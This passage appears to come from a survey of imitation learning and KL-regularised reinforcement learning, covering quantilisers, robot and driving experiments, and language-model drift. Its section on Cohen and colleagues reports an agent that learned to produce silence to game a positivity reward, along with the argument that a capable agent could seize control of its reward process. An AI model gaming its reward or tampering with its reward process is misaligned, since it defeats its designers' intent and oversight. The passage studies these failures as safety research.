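With β = 0.1, the agent gives the better reply four times as often as before. If β is halved, the agent usually gives the falsehood. Without a penalty, the best policy always produces the single output with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder forms of it, such as repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarisation and code generation.

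### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a different way to combine a score with a base policy. Her quantiliser ranks the actions in the base policy by expected utility and picks at random from the best few per cent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) says that if the base policy weights actions by how likely a person is to perform them, the result is a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

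A quantiliser that uses the best 1% can, for example, draw 10,000 actions from the base policy, rank them by score and choose one of the top 100 at random. No action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy, because the selected actions made up 1% of the total probability and now make up all of it. If the person would cause a certain disaster one time in a million, the quantiliser causes it at most one time in 10,000, and reaches that rate only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. A maximiser would cause the disaster every time if a disastrous action had the highest score.

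By the same reasoning, the expected amount of any harm the score leaves out is at most 100 times what it would be under the base policy. Among all policies with this property, quantilisation has the highest expected utility, because it raises the probability of the best actions as far as the limit allows. In the example of the three replies, the best 1% consists of all the flattering falsehoods and some of the better replies, so the quantiliser gives a flattering falsehood 10% of the time.

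The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many decisions. Suppose the disaster requires three successive actions, each of which the person would take 1% of the time, so that the person causes it one time in a million. A quantiliser that chooses each action separately will cause it every time if each of the three has the highest score at its step. Choosing among whole plans limits the chance to one in 10,000, but the agent then has to rank complete plans in advance. Taylor also found that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

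A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection against a single rare event than a quantiliser does, because it limits only an average of the logarithms of the increases in probability, not the increase for every action. The 1% quantiliser has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base policy. An agent constrained only by a 4.6-nat limit can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 38%, and with a 10-nat limit it can reach 76%.

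### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Both methods assume that the base policy rarely does anything the trusted person would never do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the base policy is only a learned approximation of that person.

Training on log loss makes KL(person‖imitator) small and the penalty makes KL(agent‖imitator) small, but KL(agent‖person) can still be large. Suppose the person is a driver who never turns right at a certain bend, and the imitator turns right there one time in 1,000. KL(person‖imitator) is only about 0.001 nats. If the agent copies the imitator exactly, KL(agent‖imitator) is zero but KL(agent‖person) is infinite. An agent allowed a divergence of about 6.9 nats from the imitator could turn right every time.

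More recordings would reduce the imitator's error at this bend, but they help less in situations nobody has recorded. In those situations, an imitator whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty must give some probability to many actions the person would never take, because the recordings don't rule them out. An agent trained for reward can then choose whichever of these actions earns the most reward.

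Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. Its models include every computable way of predicting the next action, and a model whose program is ℓ bits long has prior weight 2^(−ℓ). The person's true policy is among these models if it is computable, so the problem does not come from a missing model.

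Let K(y) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or computes y. Let U be the agent's utility function, and E an event that has never happened before. Let v be any value below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve, and h the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. When E happens, there is a policy π with expected utility above v and

KL(π‖imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(vh) + d bits,

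where d is a small constant. The published theorem has a slightly looser factor in front, but this version follows from its proof, which goes as follows.

1. Take any model on the imitator's list and write a variant of it. The variant makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts that the person will follow a policy that achieves utility above v.
2. The variant's program needs a description of E, a description of U, a target for the search (the product vh) and a little code to search for the policy. Call the total extra length Δ. The variant's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
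3. E has never happened, so the original and the variant have made identical predictions about everything the person has done. No recording can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. Every model on the list has such a variant. Together the variants hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it.
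5. The divergence of that policy from the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits, however long the policy runs.

If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, so switching would add at most 13.9 nats to the agent's divergence from the imitator. This would be added only once, whether the agent then ran for 100 steps or 100 million. An agent can also imitate the person until E happens, which adds no divergence, and so have the whole permitted amount left for that moment.

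The bound does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data can only mean that more of the simple events have already occurred, so that those still to come take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events such as reaching a particular time step, since some very large numbers have short descriptions. The proof does not show that the next simple event will come soon, and in principle that event could come long after the agent has stopped operating. As evidence that new events are common in practice, they cite self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

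The theorem shows only that a policy with nearly maximal utility can be close to the imitator. This is dangerous only if such a policy would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues support that premise with earlier work arguing that a capable enough agent could get the most reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. Someone who thinks the reward is safe to maximise need not worry about the theorem, but also has little reason to use the penalty.

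Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would not help. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With a limit of 0.01, an agent can still do something 1% of the time that the person never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected utility, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the person. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out anything to which the base policy gives zero probability.

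### The silent teacher

Neural networks are not Solomonoff predictors, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent wrote the teacher's lines, with Mixtral as its base policy, and Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

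The researchers first tried a fixed penalty for each token, as companies commonly use, but could not find a suitable value. A low penalty stopped restraining the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. They instead gave the agent a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and designed its network so that it could not exceed the budget.

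The agents learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the rating program gave a neutral score of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few lines to establish the silence. Continuing the silence then used very little, because Mixtral had learned that patterns in a text tend to continue. This agent also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent had moderate success in moving towards silence but could not guarantee it.

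When the researchers doubled the conversation length but kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. The share of empty lines stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. A low average divergence per token is therefore not evidence that an agent has stayed close to its base policy.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

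| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. This is reasonable if the aim is to study well-optimised agents, but the 10-nat results therefore do not show how often agents learn the exploit.

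If an agent diverges from the base policy by 10 nats in order to always show a behaviour, that behaviour has a probability of about e^(−10), or one in 22,000, under the base policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. This is a guess, since they had no recordings of teachers to compare.

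The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator, with little penalty, into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It does not test whether high-reward policies are generally simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. No unprecedented event triggered the change, and the resulting behaviour was rude rather than dangerous. Mixtral imitates many writers, not a trusted person, and it is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and the training were too weak to confirm the theorem directly.

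### Limiting the agent with a conservative imitator

The conservative Bayesian imitator would close the gap. It gives each action the lowest probability from any plausible model, so it never exceeds the person's own probability while the true model is among them. Replacing the imitator's probabilities by the person's can then only reduce the divergence, so

KL(agent‖person) ≤ KL(agent‖conservative imitator).

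If the agent stays within a budget relative to the imitator, it also stays within that budget relative to the person. If the person would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, and the agent cannot do it within any finite budget. The variants in the proof of the theorem don't weaken this guarantee, because adding a model to the plausible set cannot raise the minimum.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask. In the earlier example of the driver at the bend, the imitator that kept two models assigned a 20% probability to asking. An agent that never asks therefore uses at least −ln 0.80, or 0.22 nats, of its budget at each such bend. It would use up a budget of 10 nats after about 45 bends, even if it made no attempt to earn extra reward.

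Nobody can yet build this imitator for behaviour as complex as language, because it would take too much computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Tests of ensembles in driving simulators support this caution, because all the networks sometimes missed the same hazard. Cohen and colleagues also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people. A cure for a disease, for example, might require steps no person would think of.

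### Anchoring to human play in Diplomacy

In games with human players, a similar penalty has made agents stronger. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and can rarely succeed without cooperating. In the version without conversation, players can signal their intentions only through their moves. An agent that learns by playing against copies of itself may develop conventions that no human player shares.

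Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained an imitator on human games and had a search program choose moves by expected score minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the imitator. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than the same search without the penalty and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately. In chess, search anchored to an imitator of players rated between 1900 and 1999 predicted human moves with 54.3% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for the imitator alone. The imitator alone plays well below the level of the people it learned from, partly because strong players plan ahead, and search supplies some of the planning it lacks.

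In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the penalty during training as well. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself, with a fixed imitator of human players as the anchor. They entered two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, so an equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

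| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout training | 27% (±4) | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout training, weaker | 26% (±4) | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat the imitator | 23% (±4) | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% (±3) | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins, each one standard error, are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Tests among programs gave a clearer result. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while an agent that started from the human imitator but trained without the anchor scored 15%. Starting from the imitator did not stop that agent's play from drifting away from human play as training went on.

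This success is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' theorem. In Diplomacy, the score measures what the designers want, and the agent cannot earn points by tampering with the scoring. Resembling people also helps it win, because the other players are people who expect familiar moves. After the first turn, Diplodocus made its final choice of move with λ = 0.0001, a penalty so small that even a divergence of thousands of nats would subtract less than one full game's points. The games are good evidence that an anchor helps an agent cooperate with people, but they did not test whether it prevents a rare and harmful action that earns a high reward.

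### Whether companies still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were reward-trained agents with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base policy, and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) repeated this in the conference version of the paper. This description fits the usual way of training on human ratings. Since then, much of the effort has gone into reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and are rewarded for answers that a program can check. Many of them are trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and rewards each relative to the group.

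The original GRPO includes a KL penalty, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as part of reasoning training too. In theory it has the same effect there, since Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same optimal policy for checkable rewards as for human ratings, but notes that practical algorithms only approximate it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO's version omits a weighting factor, so the penalty it applies is generally not quite the one its designers intended.

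Some developers keep the penalty but update the reference policy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company DeepSeek periodically replaced it with the latest version of the model, because thousands of training steps can take a model far from where it started. In the example of the three replies, suppose designers train an agent to the optimum with β = 0.1, make the result the new reference policy and train again with the same β. The final policy is the one that a single round with β = 0.05 would produce, and the share of flattering falsehoods rises from 8% to 78%. With enough resets, the penalty no longer keeps the agent close to the original imitator.

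Other papers have dropped the penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026), on teaching models when to reason at length, sets β to zero throughout, on the grounds that the penalty restricts exploration and can be harmful in long reasoning tasks. *iGRPO* (2026) keeps a penalty on every token. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when rewards were sparse, but the penalty it used was for moving away from a recent copy of the agent, which stabilises training without keeping the agent near human behaviour.

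The claim that all leading models have such an anchor is therefore out of date as a general description of the field, although none of these 2026 papers documents how the largest companies trained their current models. Even where a penalty remains, the reference policy is often a model that has already been trained further on selected answers or on another model's output, so staying close to it is not the same as staying close to a purely predictive imitator of people.

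## Experiments with robots and simulated driving

An open-loop test scores an imitator's predictions on recorded situations. In a closed-loop test, the imitator's actions affect the situations it faces next, so only a closed-loop test can reveal compounding error. Researchers run most closed-loop tests in simulators, video games or laboratories, where a crash does little damage.

### Corrections in video games

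Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller learned to predict the joystick position five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

| Training method | Falls per lap |
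|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning on more and more of the person's laps | No improvement over 20 rounds |
| SMILe | About two after 20 rounds |
| DAgger | Almost none after 5 rounds, none after 15 |

Training on more of the person's laps did not help because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. Foster and colleagues' bound guarantees improvement with more recordings only if the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour, and a linear function of 475 pixels almost certainly cannot represent how a person steers. DAgger did much better than its theorem guarantees, since the theorem requires on the order of 1,000 rounds for a run of this length.

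In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, while the imitator saw only features of the screen. The imitator played randomly generated stages about 4,250 units long. After plain behavioural cloning, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get free. DAgger added 5,000 new labels in each of 20 rounds. In its best version, the planner controlled a shrinking share of the steps, and Mario travelled 3,030 units per stage on average. When the planner controlled only the first round, the average was slightly lower, at 2,980, possibly because early imitators were stuck in one place for so long that their data were repetitive.

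In the third test, the model read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy was 82% without the clue, 83.6% when the model trained with correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain was small because a wrong guess affects only the clue for the next letter, not its image. All three tests involved only self-induced shift, since the tracks, stages and handwriting came from the same source in training and testing.

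### When more information makes an imitator worse

If a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 50 steps, an imitator that repeats the previous action agrees with the driver on 98% of the recorded steps. But when it drives on its own, it will never brake if it starts with the brake off.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, produced this kind of failure in five simulated tasks, including the Atari game Pong and a one-legged hopping robot. For each task they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One of them also received the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the screen. Both networks had almost no error on held-out recordings. But the network with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong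 it predicted the held-out recordings better than the other network and played worse.

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may learn to brake only when the light is on, but when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes. The paper also reproduces results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two imitators to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one imitator received the car's past positions.

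| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 (±1.79) | 1.30 (±0.78) |
| Collisions | 6.49 (±5.72) | 3.38 (±2.55) |

The imitator with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse on every measure, though the collision counts varied too much to be conclusive on their own. The imitator again caused the distribution shift itself, because the past positions it received in the test came from its own driving.

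De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, in order to find out which inputs the demonstrator responds to. The hopping robot has 14 inputs, so there are 16,384 candidate policies. They ran some of these and estimated from the total rewards which inputs were worth keeping. In the hopping task and another simple control task, a few dozen runs were enough to identify the right inputs. They could also query the demonstrator about situations in which the candidates disagreed most. This took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands in the hopping task to earn similar rewards. Queries did not work in the Atari games, probably because agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect guide to reward.

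The search also works less well when each input mixes several features of the scene, as raw pixels do. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the 2019 tests used simplified environments in which the researchers had added the misleading input themselves. Its method deals only with the previous action but learns from recordings alone, with no test runs or queries.

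### Large collections of human driving

A very large data set does not necessarily solve these problems. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), of the self-driving car company Waymo, found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough for behavioural cloning to handle complex driving, even though separate software interpreted the sensor data and carried out the planned movements. They therefore added disturbances to the recorded driving to create collisions and departures from the road. They also added terms to the training loss that penalised such events and rewarded progress. The resulting model could drive a real car.

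Pomerleau used shifted images to teach ALVINN how to return to the driver's path. The network in ChauffeurNet learned from penalties which outcomes are bad, information that is missing from recordings of good driving.

A later Waymo study, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), compared imitation alone with imitation combined with reinforcement learning on simple rewards. The researchers used training data from more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios that the training data covered thoroughly. In the hardest group, adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38% relative to imitation alone, so up to 62% remained.

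Testing on the hardest scenarios makes rare situations common, which is a mild form of external shift. Imitation did worst on these scenarios, which is consistent with the theory, since the bounds for behavioural cloning weaken in proportion to how much more common a situation has become. The reward helps because it still applies where there are few demonstrations.

### Why robots carry out actions in chunks

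A typical robot today runs a diffusion model that receives the latest one or two camera frames, and it carries out actions in chunks lasting up to about a second. Longer chunks usually increase success up to a point, then reduce it because the robot cannot correct its errors between observations.

Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem shows that executing actions in chunks can limit compounding error, tested this on a simulated robot that had to hang up a tool. They trained the imitator on 100 expert runs and gave it the full state of the simulation, so the benefit of chunks could not come from compensating for missing information. Slightly longer executed chunks greatly increased the success rate. The number of actions the network predicted at a time mattered much less than the number the robot carried out, as the theorem implies.

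In the unstable running task, where action chunking had worsened performance, adding noise to the demonstrations improved the imitator about as much as more elaborate iterative methods did. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones had catastrophic results.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that chunks help mainly because human demonstrators are non-Markovian, meaning that their actions depend on the past as well as the present situation. Suppose a person always pauses for ten steps before picking up a table leg. The frames during the pause look identical, so an imitator that sees only the latest frames learns to start moving with a probability of one in ten at each step. Its pauses will last ten steps on average, but about 4% will last more than 30. In practice the problem can be worse, because diffusion policies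 tend to overfit, and a robot that has repeated a movement once often keeps repeating it. If the robot carries out a chunk that covers the whole pause, it can reproduce the pause exactly.

This is a failure of realisability, because the demonstrator acts on a history that the model does not receive. Zeng and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated tasks, most thoroughly in one where a robot screws a leg into a table top. They wrote a program that did the task using only the current and previous states, and a second version with hidden pauses and a hidden number of repeated alignment movements. A person also demonstrated the task. The imitators predicted 15 actions at a time, at ten actions per second, and carried out between 1 and 15 of them. For each setting, they ran 500 test episodes with each of five saved versions of the network and reported the best.

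| Demonstrator | Demonstrations | Frames the imitator sees | Best number of actions per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 200 | 2 | 6 |
| Program without memory | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Program without memory | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| Program with hidden pauses and repetitions | 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Program with hidden pauses and repetitions | 1,000 | 12 to 20 | Fewer than 4 |
| Person | 200 | 16 or 20 | 1 or 2 |

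In the other three tasks, too, longer chunks helped when the demonstrations came from people, and single actions worked best when the demonstrations came from a program without memory. People are also less precise and less consistent than a program, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. Comparing the two programs isolates that effect better, because the second is the first with history-dependent behaviour added.

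### Expert corrections as a test of compounding error

Zeng and colleagues then tested the older explanation, that chunks help because they limit compounding error. If it is correct, teaching the imitator to recover from its mistakes should make long chunks less necessary. This training should help most when the imitator acts one step at a time, and the best chunk length should move towards one.

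They used a form of HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when a correction is needed. They started with imitators trained on 200 demonstrations from one of the two programs and corrected them separately for each chunk length.

1. They ran the imitator until it had failed 50 times.
2. A person watched each failure and marked the moment at which the robot had started to go wrong.
3. The software reset the simulation to that moment, and the program that had given the original demonstrations completed the task from there.
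4. They added 40 of these corrections to the training data and trained the imitator further.

They did this three times for five chunk lengths and both programs, so one person had to annotate 1,500 failures. The results shifted slightly in favour of shorter chunks for the program without memory, but they found no noticeable shift for the program with hidden pauses and repetitions. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and screwing failures, but the robot still got stuck repeating alignment movements.

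This agrees with DAgger's theorem, which guarantees performance only relative to the best policy the model can represent. An imitator that receives only two frames cannot represent the policy of a demonstrator who counts to ten, and the corrections depend on the same hidden count as the original demonstrations. Further rounds may even reinforce the ambiguity.

The test is limited evidence against compounding error. It covers one task and three rounds, and the corrected imitators used chunks of only 1, 3, 6, 10 or 15 actions, so a small change in the best length could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also added noise during the demonstrations, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Moderate noise raised success with both very short and very long chunks, but they do not consider this a clean test because the noise also made the program's hidden state harder to infer.

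The two groups disagree more in their explanations than in their results. Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped greatly when training used 50 to 100 expert runs. Zeng and colleagues also found that chunks of four worked best with 100 demonstrations from a demonstrator without memory, but this advantage disappeared with 200. Compounding error therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the difference may also arise because the expert in the tool task succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only the successful runs can make the demonstrations depend on the past even if the expert did not.

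Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues independently reached a similar view in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026). They matched the performance of action chunking without using it explicitly, both in simulation and on real robots. According to Zeng and colleagues, Lazzati's team attributes the benefit of chunking partly to better imitation of non-Markovian experts and partly to reduced compounding error.

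### Longer memory on real robots

If the imitator lacks history, it could be given more frames and react at every step. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden pauses, the best imitator of this kind succeeded in 93.2% of the simulated table-leg episodes, against 90.6% for the best imitator with two frames. This difference of 13 episodes in 500 could easily be due to chance.

The evidence from two real tasks is stronger. In one, a two-armed robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle within 30 seconds. In the other, it had to slide a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag without creasing it. Zeng and colleagues trained on 516 human demonstrations of the first task and 540 of the second, and ran 20 trials of each setting. The table shows the successes for the shortest and longest chunks they tried.

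| Frames the imitator sees | Pill, 2 actions per chunk | Pill, 8 actions per chunk | Paper, 2 actions per chunk | Paper, 8 actions per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 18 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| 12 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 13 |

The longer chunk did better in both tasks with two frames, and the shorter one did better in both with eight. In each task, this reversal is more than two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement in the best result, from 15 to 18 successes with the pills and from 16 to 17 with the paper, is much less certain.

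In the 2019 results, giving an imitator more history made driving worse. Zeng and colleagues argue that larger data sets and better network designs have since reduced this danger. But in one version of a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, success still fell substantially as the number of frames grew, and Zeng and colleagues suspect causal confusion. In the pill task, using the last saved version of a network instead of an earlier one lowered success by up to 40%.

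### Blind trials of multitask robot models

Twenty trials are too few for many comparisons. A robot that succeeds 15 times out of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere from 53% to 89%, at 95% confidence. An experiment needs about 100 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 75% and 90%.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute compared large behaviour models with policies trained on a single task, in simulation and on real robots. Large behaviour models are robot policies trained on demonstrations of many tasks, and the ones in this study extended diffusion policies. The team ran the trials blind and in random order. Blinding matters because a person who knows which policy is running may place the objects more helpfully or judge a doubtful result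 more kindly. Random order keeps gradual changes in lighting or wear from favouring one policy.

Pretraining on many tasks made the policies more successful and more robust, and the team could then teach them complex new tasks with a fraction of the data that single-task policies needed. This broadly fits the theory, since wider data should leave fewer situations uncovered. But the log-loss theorems apply only when the demonstrations come from the task the imitator will perform, so they cannot be used to predict how much demonstrations of one task help with another.

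### Changes in the world and harm that cannot be reset

Most of these experiments deliberately keep conditions the same. Zeng and colleagues, for example, ran all their real-robot tests within the same five-hour period each day to limit changes in the light. They had accidentally left out the random colour changes that would have prepared the networks for different lighting. Their results therefore concern the imitator's memory and its own errors, and provide little evidence of how well a robot would work in different light, such as in the evening.

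A change in sensors can harm imitation even if the demonstrator still makes decisions in the same way. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) describe a driver who brakes according to how slippery the road feels. The imitator has only indirect signs of slipperiness, such as wheel slip, and how these relate to the road can vary with the vehicle or the weather. The paper shows that behavioural cloning can then learn a biased policy, and that more demonstrations do not remove the bias. Bo and Ghassami instead propose imitating the action the demonstrator would most often choose in a given visible state, averaged over the hidden conditions. This improved robustness in tests on partly simulated hospital data, but they did not test it on a robot or a car.

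Laboratory trials also give little information about rare events. If a robot completes 500 test episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that performed the task 1,000 times a day would fail about six times a day. The experiments also did not include anyone trying to make the imitator fail, for example by moving an object at a bad moment or putting a misleading sign in front of the camera, so the success rates do not apply where somebody has a reason to try.

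The experiments also depend on being able to reset after a failure. Super Tux Kart returned the kart to the middle of the track after every fall, and the HG-DAgger corrections began with the simulation reset to the moment before the failure. Gao and colleagues point out that a real failure can damage an object or leave a robot unable to continue its original plan. When a slip of paper was creased, the trial counted as one failure out of 20, and the next trial began with a new slip.

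## Experiments with language models

Language models are easier to test for compounding error than robots are, because a researcher can save a conversation, change some of its lines and run the model again from the same point. What a test shows depends partly on whether it uses a base model, which is trained only to imitate, or a chat model, which has usually had some reward training as well. Most experiments use chat models.

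### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the tendency of a language model to do worse when it continues its own text than when it continues text written by people. It is a form of self-induced shift in which the actions are words.

Early evidence on how much compounding errors matter was mixed. Mistakes multiplied in Kääriäinen's 2006 example, but they did little harm in Ross and colleagues' handwriting test, where the image of each letter gave the model fresh information. A model that is continuing a text has no such outside check unless a user or a program supplies one. But human writing is full of slips and corrections, so a model that imitates it has far more examples of recovery than ALVINN had.

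In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues proposed using reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct mistakes in its own output instead of adding to them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem, which they call self-conditioning, at the level of whole answers.

### Mistakes in the context

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether language models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they carry out plans badly. They designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn the researchers name one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

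If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999, so a small gain in accuracy on single steps allows much longer runs. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best model, with 32 billion parameters, the chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

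Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell simply because the conversation was getting longer. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length was partly responsible. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors.

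A model trained to predict text by many authors should behave this way. Suppose 90% of the authors are careful and make an error on 1% of steps, while the other 10% are careless and make one on 30% of steps. Before it has any of an author's work as input, a good predictor assigns a probability of 3.9% to an error on the next step. After one error, the probability that the author is careless rises from 10% to 77%, and the predicted error rate rises to 23%. After two errors in a row, the predicted rate is almost 30%. A perfect imitator of this group would still make errors on 3.9% of steps on average, because it would write like a careful author in most runs. An imperfect imitator also makes errors of its own, which then raise the probability it assigns to the author being careless.

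Robots and language models that imitate people can drift for different reasons. ALVINN steered badly at the edge of the road because its training had not included that view. A language model may have seen plenty of text containing errors and correctly learned that more errors usually follow.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The reinforcement learning that trained them to reason may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, since they received none of their earlier reasoning and did not refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but removing older turns from the context also helped models that did not reason, which supports the second. Ordinary models told to write out their steps still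 did worse after errors, and asking models to check their earlier work did not solve this problem.

None of the models in these tests is clearly a pure imitator, and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues also looked through published records of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks for software agents. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, although they had to decide by hand what counted as a repeated mistake. The scores are from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how long current models can work.

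### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger to language models. The demonstrator is a stronger model, called the teacher, because a person could hardly label every word of thousands of machine-written texts. The smaller model, called the student, writes an answer. At each position in the answer, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

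A teacher of this kind provides much more information than a human demonstrator, who gives one choice at a time. Since its probabilities are known, designers can also minimise KL(student‖teacher), which they cannot compute from recordings of a person. But the student then imitates the teacher, so it resembles people only as far as the teacher does. If the teacher was shaped by reward training, the student also picks up the effects of that training.

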